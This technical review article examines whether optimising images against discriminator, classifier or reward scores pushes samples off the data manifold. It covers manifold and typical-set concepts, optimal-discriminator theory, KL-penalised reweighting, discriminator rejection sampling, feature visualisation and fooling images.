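# Whether optimising samples against a discriminator moves them off the data manifold

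## What are the data manifold, the support and the typical set, and how can a sample leave them?

A discriminator is a neural network trained to distinguish natural images from images made by another network. A classifier is a network that gives each image a probability for each of several labels, such as "dog" or "truck". Either one can be used to score an image, and an optimiser can raise that score by altering the image or by retraining whatever produced it. People disagree about whether this moves images away from natural ones. Some expect the images to drift towards unrecognisable patterns that score well but that no camera could record. Others expect a good discriminator to give such patterns low scores, so that raising its score brings images closer to natural ones. "Away from natural images" can mean several different things, and probability theory has separate names for them.

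### Pixel space, density and support

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 3,072 numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, which researchers call pixel space. Every possible image of that size, including television static, is a point in this space, and retouching an image slightly moves it a short distance. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

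Suppose that natural images come from some probability distribution over pixel space. The density of the distribution at a point is its probability per unit of volume there. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1. For example, a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 has a density of 10 on that interval. Density also depends on the coordinates, so densities can be meaningfully compared only within one coordinate system. Storing brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 leaves a 32×32 colour image unchanged but lowers its log density by about 17,000 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm, a factor of about 2.72).

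The support of a distribution is the smallest closed region that holds all of its probability. An image is either inside the support or outside it. A region that one photograph in a billion falls into is as much a part of the support as the most common scenes are, so no finite collection of photographs can prove that an odd image lies outside; it may just be rare. Low density is a matter of degree, so describing an image as "in a region of low density" requires choosing a threshold.

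### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a space that has the same number of dimensions everywhere and looks flat close up, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. The number of dimensions of this manifold is called the intrinsic dimension of the data.

For some artificial images the hypothesis is true by construction. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses dSprites, a set of 64 by 64 greyscale pictures of a square, an ellipse or a heart. Each picture has 4,096 coordinates, but for a given shape four numbers determine the whole picture (size, angle, and horizontal and vertical position), so the pictures of hearts lie on a four-dimensional surface.

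Nobody has such a list of factors for photographs. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) call the hypothesis controversial and repeat two informal arguments for it from Goodfellow and colleagues. The first is that small changes of contrast or brightness turn any natural image into similar ones. The second is that pixels drawn at random almost never form a picture. This shows only that natural images occupy a tiny part of pixel space, not that this part has fewer dimensions. Random pixels would also almost never land in a tiny solid ball that has all 3,072 dimensions.

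Pope and colleagues therefore estimated the dimension. On a surface of d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a small distance r of a point grows as r^d, so d can be estimated from the ratios between the distances to a point's nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-10 they found 13 to 26, depending on how many neighbours they used. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found 26 to 43, although each image had 150,528 coordinates. As a check, they generated pictures of dogs with a network, varying only ten of its input numbers, and the estimate settled around ten.

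Later work casts more doubt on the figures than on the general picture. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) built artificial images with 100 known degrees of freedom. The nearest-neighbour method returned between 34 and 40, while their own method, which uses a trained image generator, returned 98 and 100. On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the nearest-neighbour method gave 13 or 14, and theirs gave between 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, found that preprocessing also affects the estimates. Two variants of one method gave 25 and 45 for ImageNet's koalas, but both gave about 70 after the researchers evened out the contrast of each picture. Gupta,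 Nagarsekar and Shah (2025), in *eDCF*, point out that noise inflates the estimates at fine scales. Even for 698 pictures of a sculpted face that supposedly vary in only three ways, the eight methods in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gave estimates from 3.5 to 25.7.

So the intrinsic dimension of photographs is uncertain by a large factor, but most estimates are far below the number of pixels. The clearest exception in Stanczuk and colleagues' comparison is an estimate of 706 for MNIST from a linear method, which counts the dimensions of the flat space containing a curved surface rather than those of the surface itself.

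The claim that data lie on a manifold is less certain than the claim that they are low-dimensional. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) notes that three lines meeting in a Y are one-dimensional but do not form a manifold. Nothing rules out such branching among images. Choi (2026), in *Manifold Hypothesis*, shows how to certify, under stated assumptions, that a smooth surface passes near all of the data, but stresses that this does not prove the support itself is a manifold.

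Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that images lie on several disconnected pieces with different dimensions. They base their test on the theorem that a network continuously transforming one connected cloud of random inputs can only produce a connected set of images. If natural images fall into separate pieces, some of the network's outputs must therefore lie in the gaps. When they trained a separate generator for each class of CIFAR-10, on the same total computing budget as a single generator, the standard error score for sample quality (lower is better) fell from 146.7 to 133.3. Splitting the data at random gave 154.7, worse than the single generator. On CIFAR-100, the split by class did much worse than the single model, which they attribute to too few images per class. This evidence is indirect, but the theorem still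 implies that a generator can produce images from between the pieces without any optimisation pressure, because it is continuous.

For the effect of optimisation, the thinness of the set matters more than its exact shape. If the natural images around a CIFAR-10 photograph vary in 26 directions out of 3,072, a random step has on average less than 1% of its squared length along the surface, and the rest leads off it. An optimiser's steps are not random, so theory and experiment have to settle which way they point. Real photographs also carry sensor noise, which puts them slightly off any exact surface, so "off-manifold" has to mean far off compared with that noise. In terms of density, an off-manifold sample lies where natural images have no density or almost none.

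### The typical set

In many dimensions, the point of highest density can be very unrepresentative of the samples. The simplest example is a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn independently for each of 3,072 coordinates. The log-density at a point x is a constant minus half the squared distance of x from the centre, so the density is highest at the centre. But a sample's squared distance from the centre is a sum of 3,072 squared numbers that average 1 each, so it is close to 3,072, and the distance itself is close to 55.4.

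*A Sampling-Based Domain Generalization Study with Diffusion Generative Models* (2023) quotes a bound on how far samples from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions stray from a distance of √(d−1) from the centre. At most a fraction (4/c²)·e^(−c²/4) of the probability lies more than c from that distance. With d = 3,072 and c = 5, all but about 3 samples in 10,000 land between 50.4 and 60.4 from the centre. The density at the centre is about 10^667 times the density at a typical sample, a difference of 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats in log density. Yet the chance that a sample falls within even half the usual distance of the centre is below 1 in 10^424.

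Samples almost never land near the centre, where density is highest, because that region has so little volume. Moving from a distance of 55.4 to a distance of 27.7 raises the density by 1,152 nats, but it shrinks the volume of a ball with that radius by a factor of 2 to the power 3,072, or about 2,129 nats. Probability is density times volume, so the loss of volume outweighs the gain in density. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) gives the example of a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but the samples all look like static.

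The typical set is the thin shell where the samples fall. Formally, it contains the points whose −log p(x) lies within some tolerance of the distribution's entropy H, which is the average of −log p(x) over its samples. It excludes points that are too probable as well as points that are too improbable, which is one reason why a high likelihood does not guarantee that an image is normal.

The definition of the typical set has its own weaknesses. The point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 is √3,072 from the centre and its −log p(x) exactly equals the entropy, so it belongs to the set, yet it is a perfectly flat image that no sample will ever resemble. *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) notes more generally that a typical vector must be the right distance from the centre, but that this distance is not sufficient. Zhang,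 Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also object that preferring this set over similar ones is arbitrary. The Gaussian case illustrates this, since the solid ball of radius 61 also holds nearly all of the samples and includes the centre.

The support of a Gaussian is the whole space, so no sample can leave it, but almost every point in that space lies outside the typical set. If the manifold hypothesis is roughly right, natural images have a support that a sample can leave. They presumably also have a typical set inside that support, so a sample could leave the typical set while staying on the manifold.

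### Networks that make and score images

A generator is a network that turns random numbers, called latent variables and written z, into an image. There are usually far fewer latent variables than pixels. The images that a generator with 128 latent variables can produce form a set of at most 128 dimensions in pixel space.

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator and a discriminator train against each other. The discriminator learns to tell natural images from the generator's current output, and the generator adjusts its weights so that the discriminator rates its output as natural. Brehmer and Cranmer (2020), in *Flows for simultaneous manifold learning and density estimation*, describe the original GAN as training on a stand-in for the ratio between the densities of natural and generated images. They contrast GANs with normalising flows, which are invertible generators with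 as many latent variables as pixels and a density that covers all of pixel space.

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. Training adds noise of varying strength to natural images, and the network learns the direction in which a noisy image would become more probable. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in the directions the network predicts. Stanczuk and colleagues prove that close to the data manifold, at low noise, the true direction points almost straight back to the manifold. A diffusion model therefore tends to move samples towards the data, at least as far as the network has learned the directions correctly.

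### Four kinds of pressure

The most direct way to raise a score is to change the image. The score comes from a classifier, a discriminator or a reward model (a network that predicts how much people will like an image) whose weights are fixed. An optimiser computes how the score responds to each of the 3,072 pixel values, changes them all slightly to raise the score, and repeats. The changes can go in any direction, including the roughly three thousand that lead off the data manifold, and the result depends on how the score behaves where there were no training images.

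GAN training updates the generator's weights instead of the samples directly, and the discriminator keeps learning from the generator's newest samples. A pattern that fools the discriminator at one step is labelled fake at the next. Conclusions about a fixed score therefore need further argument before they apply to GAN training.

One can also keep a trained generator g fixed and search for a latent variable z whose image g(z) scores well. The image then stays within the set of outputs g can produce, but how close that keeps it to the data depends on g. The set includes whatever g produces in the gaps between separate pieces of the data, as well as outputs for values of z that ordinary sampling would almost never supply. A standard Gaussian z with 128 coordinates typically has a length of about 11.3, but a search may reach lengths of 30 or close to 0, where g was hardly ever trained.

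Reweighting acts on a whole distribution. It can replace a generative model's density m(x) with one proportional to m(x)·e^(βs(x)), where s is the score and β sets how strongly the score affects the result. Where m is zero the product is also zero, so exact reweighting never takes samples outside the model's support. It can still make samples that were rare under the model very common. Suppose one sample in a million scores 20 points above the rest, which all score alike. With β = 1, those rare samples gain a factor of about 485 million and make up 99.8% of the new distribution. Guidance, the common method for diffusion models, approximates such a reweighting by adding the gradient of s to every denoising step. Because the reweighting is only approximate, guided samples are not guaranteed to stay within the support.

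### Two failures and two divergences

A generator can fail by producing off-manifold samples or through coverage failure, where some natural images have almost no chance of appearing, even if every image that does appear looks natural. For example, a face generator that produces only flawless images of one person stays on the manifold but covers almost none of it.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another, and how heavily it penalises each of the two faults depends on its direction. KL(generated, data) is the average of log(generated density / data density) over generated images. KL(data, generated) swaps the two densities and averages over natural images. Three invented generators illustrate the difference.

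| Generator | KL(generated, data) | KL(data, generated) |
|---|---|---|
| Half its output is natural, half is static outside the data's support | infinite | 0.69 nats |
| Draws perfectly from one half of the natural images, never from the other | 0.69 nats | infinite |
| Data are the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian; the generator's samples have half the spread | 977 nats | 2,479 nats |

KL(generated, data) heavily penalises samples that leave the data, and it is infinite if even one in a million falls outside the support. It penalises missing images only slightly, so a generator that omits half of the data but otherwise matches it has a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69 nats. KL(data, generated) instead penalises missing images heavily and samples outside the data lightly.

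A simple split into "on" and "off" the manifold would miss the failure in the Gaussian row. The shrunken generator's samples lie about 27.7 from the centre, where the data density is 1,152 nats higher than at a typical data point, so none of them is off-manifold by the definition above. But they are too close to the centre to be in the typical set, and almost none fall in the shell where the data lie. Both divergences register this coverage failure, even though every sample has high density.

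Infinity appears in the table because a sample is either inside the support or outside it. If the data density is very low but not zero at the bad samples, their contribution to KL(generated, data) is finite and grows with their share. For example, if one generated image in a hundred lies where the generated log density exceeds the data log density by 1,000 nats, those images add ten nats to the divergence. If natural and generated images lie on two thin surfaces that hardly intersect, both divergences are infinite, however close the surfaces are. The divergences then can't be used to tell an image just off the data surface from static. That requires a measure of distance in pixel space or in some space of image features.

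## What does the mathematics of discriminators predict?

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), the paper that introduced GANs, uses the training objective to derive an exact formula for the score an ideally trained discriminator gives each point in pixel space. The formula shows that the same score can move samples away from the data or onto it, depending on how an optimiser uses it.

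### The optimal discriminator

Let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that image x is natural. Training raises the average of log D(x) over natural images plus the average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated ones. Write p_data for the density of natural images and p_g for the density of generated images. A single point x then contributes

p_data(x)·log D(x) + p_g(x)·log(1 − D(x)).

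A network that could represent any function could choose D(x) separately at each point. The expression peaks where its derivative, p_data/D − p_g/(1 − D), equals zero, which gives

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

Most discriminators first compute an unbounded number, the logit, and then squash it into a probability. The logit equals log(D/(1 − D)), so for the optimal discriminator it is

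log p_data(x) − log p_g(x),

the logarithm of the density ratio. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio, unlike either density, is the same in every coordinate system. But it does not depend on how large the densities are. An image gets a high logit if natural images are a thousand times denser there than generated ones, even if neither kind would turn up there in a trillion draws.

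When the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, the optimal discriminator D* is 1/2 and its logit is 0 everywhere. The score then has zero gradient, so optimising samples against it does not move them.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, away from that point, the objective's best value is 2·JSD − log 4. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from the data and from the generated images to an equal mixture of the two. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2 (about 0.69 nats) for distributions that do not overlap. Two of the invented generators in the previous section's table, the one whose output is half static and the one that omits half of the natural images, both have a JSD of 0.22 nats. So the original objective penalises samples outside the data about as much as gaps in coverage, which neither KL divergence does.

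### Climbing, reweighting and matching

An optimiser can move each sample in the direction that increases the discriminator's logit until the logit stops rising. Another option is to leave the samples where they are and weight each one by D/(1 − D), which equals p_data/p_g for an optimal discriminator. Multiplying p_g by this ratio gives p_data, so the reweighting recovers the data distribution exactly, provided the generator's density is positive wherever the data's is. GAN training tries to make the generator's distribution match the data's, so that the ratio becomes 1 everywhere.

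One-dimensional examples show how far apart these uses can lead. Let the data follow N(0,1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the generator produce N(1,1), so that its samples sit one unit too far to the right. The logit is

(x − 1)²/2 − x²/2 = 1/2 − x.

Ascent on this discriminator's logit moves x towards minus infinity, even though the discriminator is optimal. D is 0.62 at x = 0, where the data are densest, and rises to 0.99997 at x = −10, although fewer than one data point in 10^23 lies beyond −10. D is so high there because it depends only on the ratio of the two densities, and the density of generated samples at −10 is 36,000 times lower than that of the data.

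For data from N(0,1) and a generator producing N(m,1), the optimal discriminator's logit is m²/2 − m·x, which has slope −m. At m = 1 the slope points the right way, because moving every generated sample left by one unit turns N(1,1) into N(0,1). If the discriminator stays optimal as the generator changes, the slope shrinks as m approaches 0 and vanishes when the distributions match. But a discriminator fixed at m = 1 keeps a slope of −1 everywhere, and following it moves the samples past the data.

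If the generator is instead centred correctly but too wide, with variance 4, the logit becomes log 2 − 3x²/8. This peaks at 0, so ascent stops at the mode of the data. The samples stay within the data, but they all end up at one point, so coverage fails completely. With 3,072 such coordinates, that point is the centre of the Gaussian, which lies far outside the typical set and has a logit 1,152 nats above that of a typical data point.

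A generator with half the data's spread gives the logit 3x²/2 − log 2, which rises without limit in both directions. In 3,072 dimensions, its samples start well inside the shell where the data lie. Ascending the logit therefore moves them out to that shell, where the logit is about 2,479, and then past it indefinitely. At twice the shell's radius, the logit is about 16,300.

Reweighting recovers N(0,1) in all three one-dimensional cases. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that matching does too if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the updates act directly on the generator's density. Real training updates network weights instead, and they offered no guarantee for that case. They also warned against training the generator for long without updating the discriminator, because the generator may then map many latent inputs to the same image. This can happen because the average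 of a fixed score is linear in the generator's distribution, so the generator maximises it by putting all the probability on the highest-scoring points.

### What a KL penalty and best-of-n guarantee

A common safeguard is to charge the optimiser for moving away from the distribution it started from. Let p be that original distribution and r(x) the score, and let the optimiser choose a new distribution q to maximise

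(average of r under q) − β·KL(q, p),

where β sets the price of moving. Define q*(x) = p(x)·e^(r(x)/β)/Z, with Z the average of e^(r/β) under p. Then r equals β·log(q*/p) + β·log Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

β·log Z − β·KL(q, q*).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the optimum is q* if Z is finite. This is the reweighting described in the previous section, with strength 1/β.

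The optimum therefore never leaves the support of p, but this is a weak guarantee. If p = N(0,1), r(x) = x and β = 0.1, then q* is N(10,1), which lies inside the support of p because a Gaussian covers the whole line. Yet p produces a value above 10 less than once in 10^23 draws. Moving from p to q* raises the average score by 10, while the penalty for a divergence of 50 nats, weighted by 0.1, is only 5. The guarantee is equally weak for a normalising flow, whose density covers all of pixel space. For any generator, it also applies only to the generator's own support, not to that of the data.

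When the reward is the optimal logit, the choice of β is critical. At β = 1, the optimum is the data distribution. A weaker penalty overshoots it, as the table shows for data from N(0,1).

| Generator | Optimal logit | End of ascent | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(1,1) | 1/2 − x | minus infinity | N(0,1) | N(−9,1) |
| N(0,4) | log 2 − 3x²/8 | 0 | N(0,1) | N(0, 0.13) |
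| N(0,1/4) | 3x²/2 − log 2 | plus or minus infinity | N(0,1) | none, because Z is infinite |

A bounded score limits how much q* can exceed p. If r is the probability D itself, which lies between 0 and 1, then q* can exceed p by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Best-of-n selection, which draws n samples from p and keeps the one with the highest score, has a tighter limit. The selected sample can lie in a region only if at least one of the n draws does, and the chance of that is at most n times the region's probability under p. The selected sample's density is therefore at most n·p(x), and its KL divergence from p is at most log n, whatever the score. If a generator produces a broken image once in a million draws, best-of-1,000 selection returns one at most once in a thousand runs. The rate is very close to that limit if the score always ranks broken images highest.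 With p = N(0,1) and r(x) = x, the best of 1,000 draws averages about 3.2, and raising that average to 10 would take about 10^23 draws.

### When the supports do not meet

The Gaussian examples assume that both densities are positive everywhere. If natural images lie on one thin surface and a generator's images lie on another, the density ratio is zero or infinite on nearly all of both surfaces and undefined between them. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in their proof that the discriminator does not need to be defined outside the supports of the two distributions.

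Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that if the two supports are bounded and a distance δ apart, a smooth discriminator D can equal 1 within δ/3 of the data and 0 within δ/3 of the generated images. This discriminator never errs and reaches the highest possible value of the training objective. Its slope is zero at every natural and generated image, so a generator can learn nothing from it. They extended the result to surfaces that cross. If both surfaces have fewer dimensions than pixel space, an arbitrarily small random shift leaves them with an overlap of zero probability, and the JSD then stays at log 2 however close they are.

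The training objective averages only over natural and generated images, so it does not constrain the discriminator D elsewhere. When samples are optimised against a fixed D, this lack of constraint matters more than D's flat slope. For example, D could equal 1 across a region of static that the generator never produces, and the objective would not change. An optimiser that reached this region would get the same score as it would for a photograph.

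Arjovsky and Bottou also tested how easily real discriminators separate the two sets. They trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even against the generator trained longest. In the best case, the gradient reaching the generator under the original loss fell by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator updates.

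Most GANs use a different generator loss, −log D, which gives stronger gradients when the discriminator confidently rejects the samples. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, for an optimal discriminator and distributions with densities, the gradient of this loss equals that of KL(generated, data) − 2·JSD. The KL term penalises missing images only lightly. They took this to explain why GANs produce convincing images but omit many kinds of them. If they are right, GAN training is more likely to reduce coverage than to move samples off the data manifold.

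In *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), Fedus, Rosca and colleagues disputed the more pessimistic part of the analysis. They placed the data on a line in a higher-dimensional space and started a generator on a parallel line, where minimising the JSD provides no useful gradient. With the −log D loss and five discriminator updates per generator update, the generator still moved onto the data, though the fit got worse as they added dimensions at a fixed learning rate. A trained discriminator can therefore have a useful slope between the supports even though the objective does not require one. This slope comes from the network's architecture and training, so the theory of the optimal discriminator cannot predict where it leads at greater distances from the data.

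Adding random noise to every image makes the ratio well defined. Gaussian noise gives both distributions a positive density everywhere, and *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses this to prove that the optimal discriminator is unique, except on a set of zero volume. *Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes* (2026) instead assumes positive densities and reaches the same conclusion. Arjovsky and Bottou had proposed such noise and calculated that the resulting gradient pulls samples towards nearby natural images and pushes them away from other generated images. They also cautioned that adding noise only to the discriminator's inputs is not enough, because the generator would then optimise noise-free images. Those images occupy zero volume and so do not affect the discriminator's training, which means the generator could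 reach a low loss with meaningless pictures.

Adding noise does not prevent overshooting. Suppose the data consist of the single point 0 and the generator always produces the point 1. Gaussian noise of variance 1 turns these into N(0,1) and N(1,1). The optimal discriminator's logit is then 1/2 − x, so maximising it pushes x past 0 towards minus infinity. The uniqueness of the optimal discriminator also helps only a little, because it holds only with infinite data. No realistic training set would include a noised sample near −10, so a trained network's score there is an extrapolation.

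Another remedy limits how steeply the score can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if its values at two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. Pinto and Birmpa (2026), in *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling*, studied critics trained under such a limit for an objective based on the KL divergence. A small L makes the critic behave like the one for the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They proved that as L grows, a sequence of optimal critics converges to the log density ratio plus a constant, provided the ratio is bounded above and away from zero. For finite sets of points with no overlap, such as real training batches, the limit need not be unique. The constraint limits how much the score in the gaps between training images can differ from the scores at nearby training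 images, but it does not make the score fall with distance from the data. For example, the logit 1/2 − x is 1-Lipschitz but increases without bound as x decreases.

Lui, Cao and colleagues (2017) proved in *Implicit Manifold Learning on Generative Adversarial Networks* that if the JSD is below log 2, the generator's support must share a region of positive area with the data's. A small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee such overlap, because shifting a generator by a tiny random vector hardly changes its Wasserstein distance from the data but almost always reduces the overlap to zero.

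Lui and colleagues concluded that the JSD favours realistic samples. This holds under their strict definition, in which a realistic sample lies exactly on the data surface, but the Wasserstein distance is better at limiting how far samples fall from the surface. The generator whose output is half static easily satisfies their condition, with a JSD of 0.22. With a Wasserstein distance of 0.01, every image could lie off the surface, but their average distance from it could be no more than 0.01. The theorem also assumes that the data and generator surfaces have the same number of dimensions. A generator that spreads its images over 128 dimensions would have the maximum JSD against 43-dimensional data, however good the images looked. Lui and colleagues acknowledged that the sample quality of actual GANs does not match their theory, and listed among the likely reasons finite samples, limited networks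 and training that optimises only a lower bound on the JSD.

### Trained discriminators

An optimal discriminator would treat new photographs like those it was trained on, because both come from the same distribution. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced the image generator BigGAN, reports a test of this. BigGAN's discriminators correctly classified over 98% of the ImageNet training photographs, but only 50 to 55% of the validation photographs, which they had not seen. Stronger regularisation did not change that. The researchers concluded that the discriminator memorises the training set.

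The 50% figure alone would also fit a discriminator at equilibrium, which can only guess, but the gap between the two figures points to memorisation. Memorisation does not explain everything, however. The forum discussion *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?* points out that a discriminator that accepted only memorised images would score close to 0% on new photographs. One participant guesses that such networks behave more or less arbitrarily outside the training images and the generator's output. The published percentages cannot confirm that, but they show that the score is a poor measure of the density ratio at photographs that certainly lie on the data manifold, and there is even less reason to trust it elsewhere.

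A discriminator that memorised its training set perfectly would give no direction for improving a sample. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) observed in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* that full optimisation on a finite training set would leave a D that is nonzero only on a set of zero volume. Its score would be highest at the training photographs and constant around them. Practical discriminators are useful partly because their training stops well before this point.

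The BigGAN paper also compares a fixed discriminator with a co-trained one. The researchers took a model from ten or twenty thousand steps before it would have collapsed and froze one of its two networks. The discriminator remained stable when the generator was frozen, but freezing the discriminator made the generator collapse immediately and raised the discriminator's loss above 300, from a normal range of 0 to 3. Slowing the discriminator's learning also led to immediate collapse. The collapse with a frozen discriminator is what the one-dimensional examples predict for a score that stops adapting, although the paper does not report where in pixel space the collapsed images lay. A model already close to collapse may also be unusually fragile.

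### Correcting samples with the discriminator

The discriminator of a finished GAN can often still separate natural images from generated ones, so its logit contains information that the generator has not learned. Azadi and colleagues used this logit to decide which samples to discard. In the ideal version of their method, the sampler accepts an image with probability equal to the ratio of its data density to its generator density, divided by M, the largest value of that ratio. The accepted images then follow the data distribution exactly. Discarding all images below some threshold would not achieve this, because it would remove regions where natural images are rarer than generated ones but still occur.

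The method works only if M is finite, which rules out N(1,1) as a generator for N(0,1). For the generator with variance 4, M is 2 and the sampler accepts half of its draws. With 3,072 such coordinates, M is 2^3072 and the sampler would accept about one draw in 10^925. Azadi and colleagues had a milder form of this problem on ImageNet, where 98.9% of samples had an acceptance probability below 1 in 10,000. They therefore shifted the acceptance rule to give an image at the 80th percentile of their score a 50% chance of being accepted. This shift limits how strongly the procedure can favour the best images, so it moves the samples only part of the way from the generator's distribution to the data's.

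Discriminator rejection still helped. On a grid of 25 small two-dimensional Gaussians, the share of samples within four standard deviations of a centre rose from 70% to 90%, and the generator covered as many of the 25 clusters as before. On ImageNet, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of the best generator improved from 14.79 to 13.57 (the abstract gives 13.75). FID compares the mean and spread of natural and generated images in the features of a trained classifier, and lower is better. However, *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) tried discriminator rejection on generated text and found no improvement in the trade-off between quality and diversity, even with the best discriminator from 100 trials.

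Rejection can return only images that the generator has already produced. Later methods move samples instead, and *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) lists discriminator-driven latent sampling and discriminator gradient flow among them. The first draws latent variables z from a density proportional to p(z)·e^(logit of g(z)), where p(z) is the density of the generator's usual random inputs. This weights each generated image by D/(1 − D), so with an optimal discriminator the output follows the data distribution. A sampler can do this by taking small uphill steps on log p(z) plus the logit and adding fresh noise at each step, without which it would climb to a peak.

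A gradient flow moves samples along the slope of the log density ratio. In the example with N(1,1), this moves the whole distribution left at a speed equal to its current mean, so it slows down and settles on the data. This only works if the ratio is updated as the samples move. If the initial ratio is kept fixed, the speed stays at 1 and the samples overshoot the data unless the user stops in time.

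Discriminator guidance applies the same correction to diffusion models. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) describes it as using the discriminator's gradient to refine the direction in which the model removes noise. At each noise level, the slope of the model's log density plus the slope of the log ratio equals the slope of the data's log density:

∇log p_model + ∇log(p_data/p_model) = ∇log p_data.

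With an optimal discriminator for every noise level, the corrected model would sample from the data distribution. This holds only when the correction has a weight of exactly 1. A larger weight overcorrects, and a discriminator trained only on the uncorrected model's samples would not detect the excess.

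## What happens to an image that is pushed up the score of a fixed classifier?

A discriminator trains on natural images and on the unnatural images of at least one generator, whereas a classifier usually trains only on natural images and learns only to divide them among labels. The classifier's probabilities must also add up to 1, so a network with only the labels "dog" and "truck" has to divide the full probability between them even when the image is television static. Researchers have optimised images against such networks since 2009, mostly to find out what they respond to.

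### Gradient ascent on pixels

Feature visualisation means optimising an image until it strongly activates some part of a network, which may be the output for one label or a single unit in an inner layer. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the update as

x ← x + η·∂f(x)/∂x,

where f(x) is the activation and η is the step size. The derivative has one entry per pixel value. Repeating the step climbs towards a local maximum of f. Which maximum it approaches depends on the starting image (often random noise), the step size and the number of steps.

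Nothing in this update refers to natural images. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that unconstrained ascent produces an image full of noise and meaningless fine-grained patterns, even with a carefully tuned step size. A long run also brings out some of what the unit detects in photographs, but the patterns dominate. The article traces part of the noise to layers that shrink the image by skipping or pooling pixels, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, so some of the drift comes from the network's architecture rather than from what it learned. *Probing the Probes* (2025) still reports high-frequency artefacts from unconstrained ascent.

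To get recognisable pictures, researchers add a prior, meaning any rule that favours natural-looking images. *Feature Visualization* describes three families:

- Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They suppress real edges along with the noise.
- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can accumulate.
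- Learned priors restrict the search to a generator's outputs, or add the gradient of a density model. They give the most photorealistic results, but it becomes hard to tell what came from the classifier and what came from the prior.

With a density model p(x), gradient ascent can maximise log p(x) + log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the classifier's probability for label y. By Bayes' rule, this sum equals log p(x|y) plus a constant, so it is highest at the image with the greatest density within the class. Maximising the sum is much less likely to move the image off the data manifold than maximising p(y|x) alone, although the densest image may still lie outside the typical set.

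The result also depends on the coordinates used for the ascent. *Feature Visualization* recommends optimising the strengths of an image's spatial frequencies, scaled to carry equal energy, instead of its pixels. This does not move the maxima of f, but it changes which one the optimiser reaches. The noise in images optimised directly in pixel space therefore comes partly from the path the optimiser takes.

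*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that hand-designed priors have their own biases. Such priors also do not make the score a measure of naturalness. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimised stimuli against a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain region that responds to faces, the run with the highest predicted activation did not clearly produce the most face-like image, and a run with a lower score produced the cleanest face. The paper cautions that ascent finds patterns that exceed anything in the natural distribution.

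### Fooling images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) measured how confidently classifiers label images optimised to raise their scores. It used AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and LeNet, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. The main optimiser was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. It kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each label, mutated one of these images at random, and replaced the stored image for any label on which the mutant scored higher.

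In one version each pixel mutated independently. Within 50 generations LeNet assigned the resulting images to each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence, although they looked like static. AlexNet was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, but 45 classes had reached 99%.

The other version evolved a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which yields regular, often symmetrical patterns. After 5,000 generations, the ImageNet classifier's median confidence reached 88.11%, about the same as for natural images. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable images. The encoding did not force the results to be unrecognisable, because people had already used such formulas to breed pictures of recognisable objects by hand on a public website.

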